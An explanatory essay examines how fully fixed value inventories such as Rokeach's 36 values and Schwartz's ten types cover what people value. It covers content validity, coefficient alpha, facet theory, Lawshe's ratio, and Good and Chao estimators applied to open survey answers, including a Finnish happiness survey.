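# How completely fixed lists of human values cover what people value, and where value surveys fail

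## What is a closed list of human values, and where did its items come from?

A closed list of values is a fixed set of things that people may consider important, such as freedom, honesty or family security. Respondents rank or rate the items but cannot add their own. Psychologists have used such lists since the 1930s, mostly to compare the priorities of individuals, groups and countries. Two are far better known than the rest. Milton Rokeach, an American social psychologist, published a list of 36 values in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built on Rokeach's work and from 1992 onwards developed a family of questionnaires based on ten broad types of value.

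### What counts as a value

Psychologists mostly use the word "value" for something that a person or group treats as important across situations and uses to guide or judge action. The wording varies, but Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, found wide agreement on five features: a value is a belief, it concerns a desirable end or way of behaving, it applies beyond any one situation, it guides how people choose and judge, and it is ranked by importance relative to other values. By this standard, security and independence are values, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not.

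Values differ from preferences, attitudes and traits. Someone may prefer a blue tie, for example, but a preference that trivial commits them to nothing elsewhere. An attitude is a judgement about a particular object, action or situation, such as immigration or a political party, and several values can underlie it. Steinert (2023) explains in *Psychology and Value* that traits describe what people are like, while values concern what they find desirable, so a timid person may admire courage. People also give their values, but not usually their traits, as reasons for what they did.

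These distinctions partly determine what a list can contain. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz objected to survey items such as "making sure this country has strong defense forces" because they belong to one domain of life. On his definition, someone who cares deeply about strong defense forces has an opinion from which a researcher might infer a value (security, presumably). This distinction is defensible, but psychologists have also defined values in other ways. *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a 1967 master's thesis by Hollen that Rokeach supervised, cites a review of the field by Tisdale, who sorted the existing definitions into five groups based on needs, predispositions, choices, concepts or situations.

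A value item is one entry on a list, usually a word, a phrase or a short portrait of a person. A value type is a group of items that share a motive. For example, Schwartz groups national security, social order and cleanliness under "security". The value domain is the whole set of values that a list is meant to represent.

### How Rokeach arrived at 36

Before Rokeach, the dominant instrument in the field was one that Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published in 1931. It asked people to choose between concrete interests instead of showing them a list of values. From the answers, the researchers inferred how far a person leaned towards each of six orientations (theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political, religious), which they had taken from the German philosopher Eduard Spranger. The inference is shaky because the same interest can serve quite different values, as it does for two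 people interested in civil rights in an example Hollen repeats from a colleague.

Rokeach asked people to rank values directly by importance. He used two lists, which respondents ranked separately, and the final version of each has 18 entries. One list contains terminal values, which are end states worth reaching, such as freedom, wisdom or a world at peace. The other contains instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as honesty, politeness or courage.

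According to Schwartz, Rokeach collected a very large number of values from the literature, interviews with people in Michigan, and the vocabulary of personality traits. He then cut these down to a set whose members differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible in people's answers. Schwartz explains that Rokeach aimed for broad coverage because he had no theory of value types from which to sample systematically. Correlations can help narrow the list, but someone still has to decide whether "self-controlled" and "self-disciplined" name one value or two and, if one, which word to keep.

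An earlier version of the survey, from 1966, had only 12 terminal and 12 instrumental values. Hollen records the rules Rokeach's group had used to pick them in pilot studies. The group dropped synonyms, items that correlated highly, values that everyone ranked very high or very low, and values that failed to separate known subgroups of college students.

The first rule keeps the list short, and the other two have little to do with coverage. Rokeach's group removed values that nearly everyone ranked at the top because they did not help tell people apart, even though people seem to care a great deal about those values. Removing them makes sense for comparing groups, but it is nearly the opposite of what an inventory of people's values requires.

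The 1966 lists did not include happiness, family security or honesty. All three are among the final 36 values, which *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types* (de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues, 2022) reprints in full. Maturity, a meaningful life, "cooperative" and "trustful" were on the 1966 lists but were later dropped. The rule against uniformly high ranks may have kept honesty off the first version, but that is a guess. A few years of revision by the same group changed which values respondents could express. The group also added short defining phrases to make the items clearer, but Hollen found that people's rankings unexpectedly became less consistent from one occasion to the next.

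In a passage that Schwartz quotes, Rokeach says that he chose the 36 values to be "reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable", but adds that no one could yet claim that they were. His theory needed a stronger claim. As de Wet and colleagues summarise it, Rokeach assumed that each person has a relatively small number of values and that all people have the same ones, to different degrees. A short list can in principle be complete if that assumption is true, but not otherwise, however carefully its items are chosen. Schwartz thought the list fell short of Rokeach's own aim because it lacked "critical content", such as tradition and power.

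### Schwartz's ten types

Schwartz wrote in 1994 that one could study an almost infinite number of specific values, so he looked instead for a limited number of motives that might lie behind them. He reasoned that every human group has to cope with three requirements: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the coordination of people who deal with one another, and the survival and smooth running of the group. From these he derived ten types of values. Conformity, for instance, follows from the second and third requirements, because people who live together have to restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction follows from an organism's need for mastery and from the demands of dealing with others as an independent person.

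| Value type | What people who prize it want | Its parts in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Unchanged |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
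| Security | Safety and stability for society and self | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking norms | Interpersonal; rules |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

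The Schwartz Value Survey came first. Its core version has 56 items. Schwartz chose 52 of them to represent the ten types, with more items for broad types (eight for universalism) than for narrow ones (two for hedonism). The other four represent a possible eleventh type, spirituality, which he was unsure about because he could not clearly derive it from the three requirements. A later version has 57 items, but only 46 count towards the ten scores. Inner harmony, meaning in life and a spiritual life are not among the 46, so a respondent's profile on the ten types does not show how she rated them.

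The ten types form a circle in this order: self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity (with tradition just outside it), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, and back to self-direction. Neighbouring types share part of a motive. Power and achievement, for example, both have to do with social esteem. Types on opposite sides conflict in practice. For example, someone bent on personal success will often have less to give to people who need help. Schwartz sums up the circle with two axes: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement (power, achievement) versus self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence).

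The circle suggests that the ten types are like colours on a colour wheel, which is continuous, so whoever names the colours decides where one ends and the next begins. Schwartz said so when he first presented the theory in 1992, calling his own division of the space "arbitrary". Twenty years later, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 values, with good reason. In data from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who prized societal security tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while personal security predicted nothing, and a single security score had hidden this difference. The team then tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries and could tell them apart.

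According to Schwartz and colleagues, the list of 19 values covers the same continuum as the earlier list of ten but divides it more finely. Face and humility got their own names, but both grew out of items already in the older survey. Schwartz has some evidence that no major type of value is missing, though he concedes in *Basic Human Values* that no test can settle this definitively.

### Three formats, and the choice between ranking and rating

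People with little schooling had trouble rating abstract nouns on a nine-point scale, so Schwartz and his collaborators also wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in two short sentences, and respondents say how much that person is like them. The developers simplified the language until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The questionnaire comes in several lengths, including one with 40 portraits and one with 21. The 21-portrait version has only about two portraits for each of the ten value types. It takes five or six minutes and is part of the European Social Survey, which polls national samples every two years.

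| Instrument | One item | How people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rokeach Value Survey | "A comfortable life" | Give it a rank from 1 to 18 within its list |
| Schwartz Value Survey | "Social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)" | Rate it from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance) |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people." | Tick one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all" |

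Rokeach asks respondents to rank values, while Schwartz asks them to rate each one. A full ranking of 18 values orders all 153 pairs, with no ties. The argument for ranking is that people usually have to give up some of one good to get more of another, and Rokeach thought of values as rules for deciding such conflicts. But ranks are purely relative, so someone who cares passionately about all 18 values and someone who cares about none of them can give the same ranking. Respondents may also have to make distinctions they haven't made before. When Hollen retested students after seven weeks, the values at the very top and bottom of a person's order had moved less than those in the middle. Rokeach also kept his two lists separate, so respondents never have to weigh freedom against honesty, for example.

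Schwartz preferred rating values to ranking them for several reasons. People can give two values the same mark. They can also reject a value outright, which matters when comparing cultures because one group may want to avoid what another prizes. Researchers can add items without changing the marks on the rest, whereas adding a nineteenth value to a ranking may shift all the others.

Some people rate almost everything as very important, so Schwartz recommends that researchers correct for each person's average rating. For example, one respondent might give freedom 7 and wealth 5, with an average of 6 over the whole survey, while another gives them 5 and 3, with an average of 4. After subtracting the averages, both have +1 for freedom and −1 for wealth. The correction keeps ties and the distances between ratings, but it removes their absolute level, which is part of what distinguishes rating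 from ranking. Researchers have separately studied how much the format changes what people appear to value.

### Sampling people and sampling items

A values survey can be "representative" in the sense that its respondents represent a population or that its items represent the range of human values. Readers often take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

Schwartz's early samples represented national populations poorly, as he disclosed. His 1994 article draws on 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, but 83 of the 97 samples consisted of school teachers or university students. Later work with the portraits used representative samples in eight countries, including about 5,800 people in Italy. A researcher can use these data to say how Italians rate the portraits, but not how they rate a value that has no portrait. Adding respondents reduces random error in the estimates, but it doesn't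 make up for items missing from the questionnaire. Conversely, a psychologist who gave a complete list to thirty undergraduates would learn very little about what Italians value.

Sampling values also differs from sampling people because there is no register of human values to draw from. A pollster who wants a sample of Italian adults can often draw names at random from an address list or a population register. Rokeach drew on books, interviews and trait words, and then used his judgement. Schwartz chose items that seemed to him to express motives he had already derived. Both procedures are reasonable, but neither gives a known chance of selection to a value that the researcher did not think of.

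AI researchers now use these inventories too. They label passages with the value types they appeal to, and they give the questionnaires to language models and score the answers as they would a person's. Some also state training targets in the same vocabulary. For example, a developer might ask for a model that puts benevolence above power. All of these uses rely on Rokeach's and Schwartz's decisions about which values to include.

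## What does it mean for a list to represent a wider set of values?

Content validity is the degree to which a measure's items represent everything it should cover. A depression questionnaire with questions about mood but none about behaviour has poor content validity, because depression also changes what people do. Clinicians can check a depression questionnaire against the known symptoms. Values have no such reference list, so a claim that an inventory is representative has to be supported in some other way.

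### Relevance and coverage

The psychologist Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways a measure can go wrong. It can leave out important parts of what it is supposed to measure, which he called "construct underrepresentation", or people's scores can differ for unrelated reasons, which he called "construct-irrelevant variance". He thought every assessment has both problems. In a values survey, some respondents rate everything as very important, which produces irrelevant variance. Subtracting each respondent's average rating corrects for this, but no such correction can recover a value the survey omits.

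Messick stressed that the items must together cover all the important parts of the domain, in addition to each being relevant. All 36 of Rokeach's entries are plainly values, but Schwartz could still criticize the list for lacking tradition and power.

It is less clear what makes a part important. For tests of skill, Messick mentioned judging this by what people actually do in the domain or by what distinguishes experts in it, and he expected these two standards to favour different tasks. If similar standards were applied to values, the second would exclude those that Rokeach's group dropped because everyone ranked them very high, but the first would probably include them.

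Test builders also have to decide where the domain ends. They often do this by analysing a job or a curriculum, but values have neither, so the boundaries have to come from theory. Messick regarded theory as a primary basis for drawing them in any case. Schwartz's three requirements of human life are a theory of this kind. A psychologist can check whether a questionnaire has items for every motive in the theory, but this won't reveal a motive that the theory leaves out.

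How much an omission matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of test scores, not to the test itself. To conclude that Italians rate security above power, a researcher needs only good measures of those two values. But the conclusion that Italians value security most is false if they care more about something that isn't on the list.

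### Treating items as a sample

Domain-sampling theory treats the items on a test as a random sample from a much larger domain, just as a pollster treats respondents as a random sample from a population. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* illustrates this with vocabulary. English has too many words to test anyone on all of them (over 500,000, according to the chapter), but a tester can draw a few dozen at random and ask how closely people's scores on those words would track their scores on the whole dictionary.

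The answer depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r. If the domain is very large and the items have equal variance (the usual measure of how much scores differ between people), the correlation between the k-item score and the domain score is

√(k·r / (1 + (k−1)·r))

To see why, suppose each item has a variance of 1, of which a portion r is common to all the items and the remaining 1 − r is specific to that item. When the tester adds up k items, the common portions reinforce one another and contribute k²·r to the variance of the total. The specific portions are unrelated, so they partly cancel out and contribute only k·(1 − r). The common share of the total variance is therefore k²·r / (k²·r + k·(1 − r)), which simplifies to k·r / (1 + (k−1)·r). The correlation between the total and the domain is the square root of this share.

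With r = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Number of items | Squared correlation with the domain | Correlation with the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The short version of Schwartz's portraits has about two per value type. If its two security portraits correlated at 0.2, people's scores on them would correlate at only about 0.58 with the scores they would get from infinitely many security portraits. That figure would be higher if the two portraits correlated more strongly, but two is still few, and going from two to ten portraits helps much more than going from ten to twenty.

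The domain-sampling formula works for one value type at a time, because it needs a total that can vary from person to person. A complete list of values may not have such a total. In Rokeach's survey, for instance, the ranks from 1 to 18 add up to 171 for every respondent. A psychologist can use domain sampling to estimate how well two portraits represent all possible security portraits, but not to find out whether the ten value types, such as security and power, represent everything people value.

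### How a consistent scale can miss half of its domain

The squared correlation in the table is also known as coefficient alpha, or Cronbach's alpha, after the psychologist Lee Cronbach. It is by far the most common statistic for internal consistency, meaning how strongly the items on a scale correlate with one another. A high alpha does not by itself show good coverage, even though alpha also estimates how closely the scale tracks its domain.

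But the researcher knows only how strongly the items on the test correlate with one another. To make that estimate, she has to assume that the items in the rest of the domain correlate just as strongly. If the test builder left out a part of the domain that is only loosely related to the rest, the assumption is false, and she can't tell from the respondents' answers.

*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives the example of a made-up 12-item test. The items fall into groups of six, four and two, which might be questions about anger, depression and anxiety in a test of neuroticism. Items correlate at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 within these groups, respectively, and at 0.2 between groups. Alpha for the whole test is 0.84, but only 54% of the variance in the scores comes from something all 12 items share.

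Suppose the test builder had thought only of the six anger questions. They correlate at 0.5 with each other, so alpha is 6 × 0.5 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or 0.86, which is slightly higher than for the full test even though half of the items are missing. Taken at face value, that alpha implies a correlation of about 0.93 with the domain. But the same figures give a correlation of only 0.37 between the anger score and the combined score on the six missing questions, so the anger score accounts for about 14% of the variance in the half that the test builder forgot.

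Alpha rose because the missing items had only weak correlations with the anger questions. The same thing can happen when researchers trim a questionnaire to make it more consistent, since the items that fit worst may be the only ones from their part of the domain. Rokeach's group did roughly the opposite and dropped items that correlated highly with others. This helps with breadth but leaves one item per value, with no second item to check how well the first measures it.

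### The objection that nobody draws items at random

Jane Loevinger, another American psychologist, objected in 1965 that test builders do not draw items at random from a defined population. They write them, or collect them and choose the ones they like. This is true of Rokeach and Schwartz. McDonald, a defender of domain theory, agrees in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (2003) that writing items is unlike drawing people at random. He suspects that item writers usually write their best items first, so that later ones are weaker, belong less clearly to the domain and begin to fall into subgroups.

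Cronbach and three colleagues developed one response, generalizability theory, in a 1972 book. They asked how far a researcher can generalise from the items, raters or occasions in a study to others she would have accepted in their place. In the simplest case only the items vary, and the theory splits each rating into four parts. Suppose the average rating across a set of security items is 4.5, people rate social order 0.5 higher than the average item, and Anna rates security items 1 point higher than the average person does. These three parts add up to a predicted rating of 6 for Anna on social order, so if she gives it a 5, the remaining part is −1.

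Researchers then estimate how much of the variance comes from differences between people and how much from the remainder. If the shares are 0.2 and 0.8, the average of ten items has a generalizability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or 0.71, as in the table above. This method is more flexible than alpha because a researcher can add terms for raters or occasions and see which source of error is largest.

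The theory doesn't really remove Loevinger's objection. As McDonald points out, it still treats the existing items as a random and representative sample of items that nobody has written yet. A researcher can say more precisely what she is generalising to, but she has to judge for herself whether the unwritten items would resemble the written ones. The calculation can help with the items she has. *The use of generalizability theory for assessing relations among items within domains* (1983), for instance, describes a procedure for checking whether items that belong together on logical grounds also form a homogeneous set in people's answers. This check can show that an item is in the wrong group, but it can't detect missing items.

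McDonald's own response, behaviour-domain theory, replaces the random draw with a rule for which items belong. On his view, a psychological attribute is what all the items in a potentially endless set have in common, and a person's true score is the score she would get on the whole set. The test builder needs a clear enough description of the attribute to recognise another item of the same kind. For example, on a scale of emotional stability with questions about feeling tense and being even-tempered, a question about coping with problems would belong, but one about liking most people would not. McDonald thinks rejecting the larger domain altogether would be worse, because adding or removing a single question would then change what the test measures.

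He proposes checking whether, after writing some items, you can see how to write one more. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies runs out after nine questions. Haydn's 104 symphonies may provide enough questions to count as endless for practical purposes, and vocabulary and arithmetic come even closer to being endless.

A writer could go on producing survey items about security for a long time, so any list of them is probably only a sample. It is harder to say whether the main kinds of value can be listed in full. If Rokeach was right that there are only a few, they can be. But the usual definition of a value only allows a psychologist to recognise a new one. It gives her no way to find the next one or to know when she has found them all.

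The same few items can also belong to more than one domain. In a thought experiment, McDonald starts with some questions about anxiety and considers adding questions about feeling anxious either when alone or in a crowd. The total score from either set might fit well with the original questions, but the two sets would also measure extraversion, in opposite directions. The original questions don't determine which extension is right. Schwartz's security items raised a similar problem until he and his colleagues separated personal from societal security.

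McDonald concedes that the idea of an endless domain suits some applications well, some poorly and some not at all. He advises test builders to ask first whether such a domain exists for the attribute they want to measure, and to accept that it may not. His theory is also about tests of a single attribute, so it can justify treating a handful of portraits as a measure of security, but it gives much less support to the claim that ten types cover what people value.

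### Defining the domain before choosing the items

In facet theory, founded by the social scientist Louis Guttman, researchers reverse the usual order of work by defining the domain before they choose any items. They define it with a "mapping sentence" that has several slots. Each slot is a facet with a fixed set of options, and each combination of one option per facet is a cell. The researchers then select or write items for every cell, much as a pollster might sample separately from every region of a country.

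Facet theorists have worked this out in detail for intelligence. They define an intelligence item as a task with an objectively correct answer. One facet is the material, which can be verbal, numerical or spatial. Another is the mental operation, which can be recalling a rule, applying it or inferring it. Combining the two facets gives nine cells, and a test with no numerical inference task clearly leaves one of them empty.

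The method can also help researchers notice a missing option. Facet theorists saw that they could classify the three kinds of material as symbolic or concrete and as physical or human. These two distinctions give four combinations, but nothing in the original scheme was both concrete and human. The theorists added interpersonal material to fill the gap, which raised the number of cells to 12.

Shlomit Levy and Guttman proposed a definition of this kind for values in 1974, and *Values of Veteran Israelis and New Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union* (Levy and Elizur, 2006) adopts it. An item counts as a value item if and only if answering it means assessing how important something is. The facets then classify what the respondent is assessing.

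Suppose a researcher asks how important a state of affairs or a way of behaving is in family life, work, politics or religion, for the good of oneself, people close by or everyone. Her mapping sentence has 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 cells. "Being honest with colleagues" would go under behaviour, work and people close by. If she had no item about religious behaviour for the good of everyone, she would see the empty cell before collecting any data. Rokeach had no comparable way of finding gaps.

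The approach has limits, however. Rokeach's "honest" mentions no area of life, so it belongs in many cells at once, as a value should under Schwartz's definition. Levy and Elizur use a definition based on whether an item asks about importance, which seems to admit the question about strong defense forces that Schwartz rejected. A list that covers the values under one definition well may therefore cover only a small part of those under the other.

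The researcher also chooses the facets. The grid above has no obvious cell for protecting a river for its own sake, or for duties to one's ancestors. She could add "nature" and "the dead" to the options for whose good is at stake, but only if someone noticed that they were missing. Facet theorists can map items by their correlations, much as Schwartz did for his circle, and draw conclusions about items that would fall between the existing ones, but they still have to start with items that somebody wrote.

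### What expert ratings can establish

Messick notes that test builders traditionally leave questions of relevance and coverage to experts. The best-known way to put a number on their judgement is the content validity ratio, which the American psychologist Charles Lawshe introduced in 1975 for employment tests. Each expert reads an item and says whether the skill or knowledge it measures is essential to the job, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If N is the number of experts and n is the number who answer "essential", the ratio is

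(n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if all of the experts consider the item essential, 0 if half of them do and −1 if none do. If 8 out of 10 experts do, it is (8 − 5) / 5, or 0.6, which is just below the minimum of 0.62 for a panel of ten in Lawshe's published table. The minimum is meant to rule out chance. If ten experts decided by tossing coins, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time, which is just over the conventional limit of 5%.

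Researchers often average the ratios to get a figure for the whole test. If ten experts rate a list of four values, and 10, 9, 9 and 6 of them consider the respective values essential, the ratios are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, with an average of 0.7. Deleting the lowest-rated item raises the average to 0.87. But if that item was the only one about religion, the list now has a higher content validity score and worse coverage.

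This can happen because the experts answer one question per item, so none of the questions cover values missing from the list. Ten psychologists could declare every item on a values survey essential, giving it a perfect average of 1.0, and could do the same after someone removed a quarter of the items. The ratio measures only how much the experts agree that the listed items are relevant.

Lawshe's method is also harder to apply to values than to jobs. Experts on a job can watch people doing it and see which skills they need, but it isn't obvious who counts as an expert on what people value. Psychologists are the natural candidates, though many of them learned the subject from the lists they would have to judge. A researcher can at least add an open question about what the list leaves out, but this only reveals a missing value if one of the experts thinks of it.

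## Can the values a list has missed be counted?

Asking ten experts an open question may turn up a missing value or two. A researcher who asks thousands of people can also see how often their answers repeat. She has probably heard most of what these people would say if nearly every answer names a value she has already recorded, but not if new values keep appearing.

Ecologists and linguists have formulas for estimating how much a sample has missed. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two years. Linguists have asked how many words a writer knew but never used in any published work. A psychologist who has collected people's answers about what they value has much the same problem when trying to estimate how many values those answers leave out.

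### Estimating what is missing from what repeats

*On species richness and rarefaction* defines the coverage of a sample as the probability that the next individual belongs to a species already found. For a survey, this is the probability that the next answer is a value someone has already named. This probability differs from a list's coverage of the value domain because it gives far more weight to a value that half the population names than to one that hardly anyone names.

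The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, published a simple estimate of sample coverage in 1953. If n is the total number of answers and f₁ is the number of values that came up exactly once, the estimate is

1 − f₁/n

In an invented survey, 200 answers each name one value. The answers include 40 different values, of which 12 come up once, 6 come up twice and 22 come up more often. Sample coverage is 1 − 12/200, or 94%.

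This works because the chance that the next answer will be new is about the same as the chance that the last one was. If the 200 answers are in random order, the last one was new only if no earlier answer named the same value, so its value must be one of the 12 that came up once. The chance of that is 12 in 200, or 6%.

Good did not go on to estimate the number of missing kinds, according to Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. The best-known formula for that comes from a 1984 article by the statistician Anne Chao. If S is the number of values seen so far and f₂ is the number that came up exactly twice, her estimate of the total is

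S + f₁²/(2f₂)

In the invented survey this gives 40 + 144/12, or 52 values, so 12 are missing.

The formula uses only the rare values because common ones would turn up in any sample and so contain almost no information about what is missing, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains for species. Suppose the rare values come up purely by chance, all at the same average rate of λ times per survey. Then the number that come up once should be λ times the number that never come up, and the number that come up twice should be λ/2 times the number that come up once. In the example, 12 values came up once and 6 came up twice, so λ is 1 and the number that never came up is also 12.

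In practice some values are much rarer than others, which makes Chao's figure a lower bound. Suppose 100 values come up once per survey on average and another 100 come up only 0.1 times. A survey will then miss about 127 of the 200. About 46 will come up once and 19 twice, so the formula will estimate that only 56 are missing. The estimate is too low because most of the very rare values don't come up at all, and the few that do aren't enough to show how many others there are.

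Other formulas give different totals for the same 200 answers. Schmitz and Rahmann review 20 methods, including these.

| Method | Formula | Estimated number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Good's coverage, applied to kinds | S/(1 − f₁/n) | 43 |
| Chao, corrected version | S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) | 49 |
| Chao | S + f₁²/(2f₂) | 52 |
| Jackknife, first order | S + f₁ | 52 |
| Jackknife, second order | S + 2f₁ − f₂ | 58 |

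Schmitz and Rahmann tested the methods on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species. Chao's estimate was usually too low, and it was far too low when the sample held only 1 to 5% of the population or when many species were rare. In one population, though, it was too high once the sample held more than 40%, so it isn't a strict lower bound. Answers about values probably resemble the difficult cases, with a few answers that come up constantly and a great many that rarely do.

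A list of the 40 values in the invented survey would cover 94% of further answers, but it would omit at least 12 of 52 values, or nearly a quarter. That is probably good enough for a psychologist who wants to describe what most people care about. But if one of the 12 is central to the life of a small religious group, the list will misdescribe everyone in the group.

### When interviewers decide that they have heard enough

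Researchers who conduct interviews need to know when they have done enough. In 1967 the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term "theoretical saturation" for the point at which more data no longer help develop a category in the theory a researcher is building. Most researchers now use "saturation" more loosely, to mean that new interviews produce little or no new information. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) quotes an old complaint that saturation is "evident mainly by declaration".

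In an earlier study, Guest and other colleagues analysed 60 interviews with female sex workers in West Africa. They found 114 themes, of which 70% appeared in the first six interviews and 92% in the first twelve. These percentages don't show that twelve interviews are enough, because they are based only on the themes found in the 60 interviews, and the participants may have had more to tell. As Guest and colleagues now point out, a percentage of this kind always reaches 100 by the last interview.

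*Big Meaning* (2025) calls the result "pseudo-saturation". Its coders found 9 distinct high-frequency codes (labels for recurring ideas) in randomly selected articles and 22 in articles an AI system selected, with no sign of saturation even in the second set. The number of ideas researchers find can therefore depend heavily on which documents they read.

Some researchers have instead calculated how likely an interviewer is to come across a theme. If 55% of a population would raise it, the chance that at least one of six randomly chosen people will raise it is 1 − 0.45⁶, or just over 99%. For a theme that only 5% would raise, twelve interviews give a 46% chance, and a 95% chance takes 59 interviews. As *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* explains, small samples pick up only the most common themes.

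Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods in a survey*, measured how quickly new themes become rarer as more people answer open questions. They simulated smaller surveys with data from an earlier one about the burden of medical treatment. After 30 respondents, the next had a 32% chance of adding at least one new theme. The chance was 24% after 50 respondents and still 12% after 100. A random sample of 150 respondents was enough to recover 92% of the themes in the original study. Like the West African percentage, this one has a fixed denominator, which here is the number of themes the original study found.

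These chances are per respondent, so they look worse than Good's estimate, which is per answer. If sample coverage is 94% and a respondent's answers are independent, a respondent who names five values has a 27% chance of adding a new one (1 − 0.94⁵).

In 2017 Tran's group used a model from ecology to predict how many more themes new respondents would add. As Guest and colleagues summarise the proposal, researchers should stop adding respondents when the information expected from one more would not justify including them. This is a sensible way to plan a survey, but under this rule a value that few people hold may never be worth finding.

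Guest and colleagues doubt that probability models suit interviews, because most interviewers choose participants on purpose rather than at random, and because not raising a theme doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it. In their own method, a researcher counts the themes in the first few interviews, say 40 in the first five, and then counts the new themes in the next two or three. If she finds only two new themes, which is 5% of the first count, she may report saturation at the 5% level. They admit that meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee saturation. The method makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't estimate how many themes are missing.

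### A Finnish survey with 779,392 mentions

*Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors* (Honka, Helander and colleagues, 2019) used answers from a Finnish website that accompanied a television series about happiness and depression in 2009 and 2010. The website received 139,462 responses, and 101,130 remained after the researchers excluded minors and people who had left out their age or gender or given implausible figures.

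The site asked people to name up to 20 key ingredients of their happiness. More than 200 suggestions appeared and disappeared on the screen, and people could click on one, search the library of suggestions or type their own. Well over a third listed nothing. The rest made 779,392 mentions, about 12 each, using 23,552 different expressions. The article gives two figures for the number of people who listed something, 62,625 and 64,286.

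Honka and colleagues kept only the expressions that occurred at least 50 times, which left 723. Honka then merged obvious synonyms by hand, such as changing "buddies" and "friendship" to "friends", which reduced the number to 472. She placed a term under one of Schwartz's types only if it clearly matched an item in his 57-item survey. She used 11 types instead of ten because recent studies had split universalism into nature and social concern. The remaining terms went into 27 new groups. The team then checked statistically which groups people tended to name together and merged some of them, which left 20.

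The terms in these 31 groups accounted for 94.30% of all mentions. Nine of the 20 new groups were common, meaning that at least 10% of the 55,539 respondents with four or more classified values named each one. They were loved ones, health, mental balance, home, work, culture, quality of relationships, intellectualism and perseverance. Overall, 73% of respondents named loved ones, which put it first, ahead of hedonism and health.

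Schwartz's benevolence type already concerns the welfare of people close to us, so his list may partly cover what Finns care about most, their loved ones. A less strict analyst might have put "family" under benevolence. Honka and colleagues argue for keeping loved ones and benevolence separate, because people may value their loved ones partly for the company. People with higher happiness scores were also somewhat more likely to name loved ones, but not more likely to name benevolence. The extra groups did not surprise the team. Schwartz accepts that there are other values but thinks their meaning varies, so one person might value health for security and another for pleasure.

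### Coverage of mentions and coverage of kinds in the Finnish answers

The 94.30% is the share of collected mentions that the analysts classified. It isn't an estimate of sample coverage, which Honka and colleagues did not calculate. They also don't report how many expressions occurred only once, but their counts limit how many there could be. Each of the 723 terms they kept occurred at least 50 times, so any expression that occurred once must be among the other 22,829. If all of those occurred once, f₁/n would be 22,829/779,392, or about 2.9%. By this calculation, which is not in their article, sample coverage was at least about 97.1%.

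Coverage is much lower when distinct expressions are counted instead of mentions. The 723 terms make up at least 94.3% of the mentions but only 3% of the expressions. The other 97% of expressions average fewer than two mentions each. Suppose that 15,000 of them came up once and 4,000 twice. These two numbers are invented, but they fit the published totals. Sample coverage would be 98%, yet Chao's formula would estimate that there are 28,125 expressions nobody used, more than the number people did use.

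Few of those unused expressions would be separate values. The count of 23,552 includes typing errors, and a misspelling is likely to occur only once, so it affects the formulas as a rare value would. Biologists have the same trouble with errors in DNA sequencing, which can make one species look like several. They often delete everything that occurs only once, but Schmitz and Rahmann warn that estimators such as Chao's then no longer apply directly. After Honka and colleagues dropped the expressions with fewer than 50 mentions, f₁ was zero. Good's formula would give the remaining 723 terms a coverage of 100%, but only because the researchers had removed all the evidence of missing values along with the misspellings.

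The analyst's decisions about synonyms matter just as much. Suppose that 4 of the 12 values that came up once in the invented survey are other words for common ones, such as "kinfolk" for "family". Merging them leaves 36 values, 8 of which came up once. Sample coverage rises only from 94% to 96%, but Chao's estimate of the total falls from 52 to 41. *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* examines a similar choice in immunology, where researchers decide which B cells belong to the same clone. The choice is probably harder for values, because two people can use the same word for different things.

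The Finnish site's suggested answers probably also raised the coverage figure. People who could click on a suggestion had less reason to find their own words, so they gave terms from the library more often and unusual terms less often. Respondents to open questions often forget some of their values, and the suggestions may have reminded people of these, but only of those in the library.

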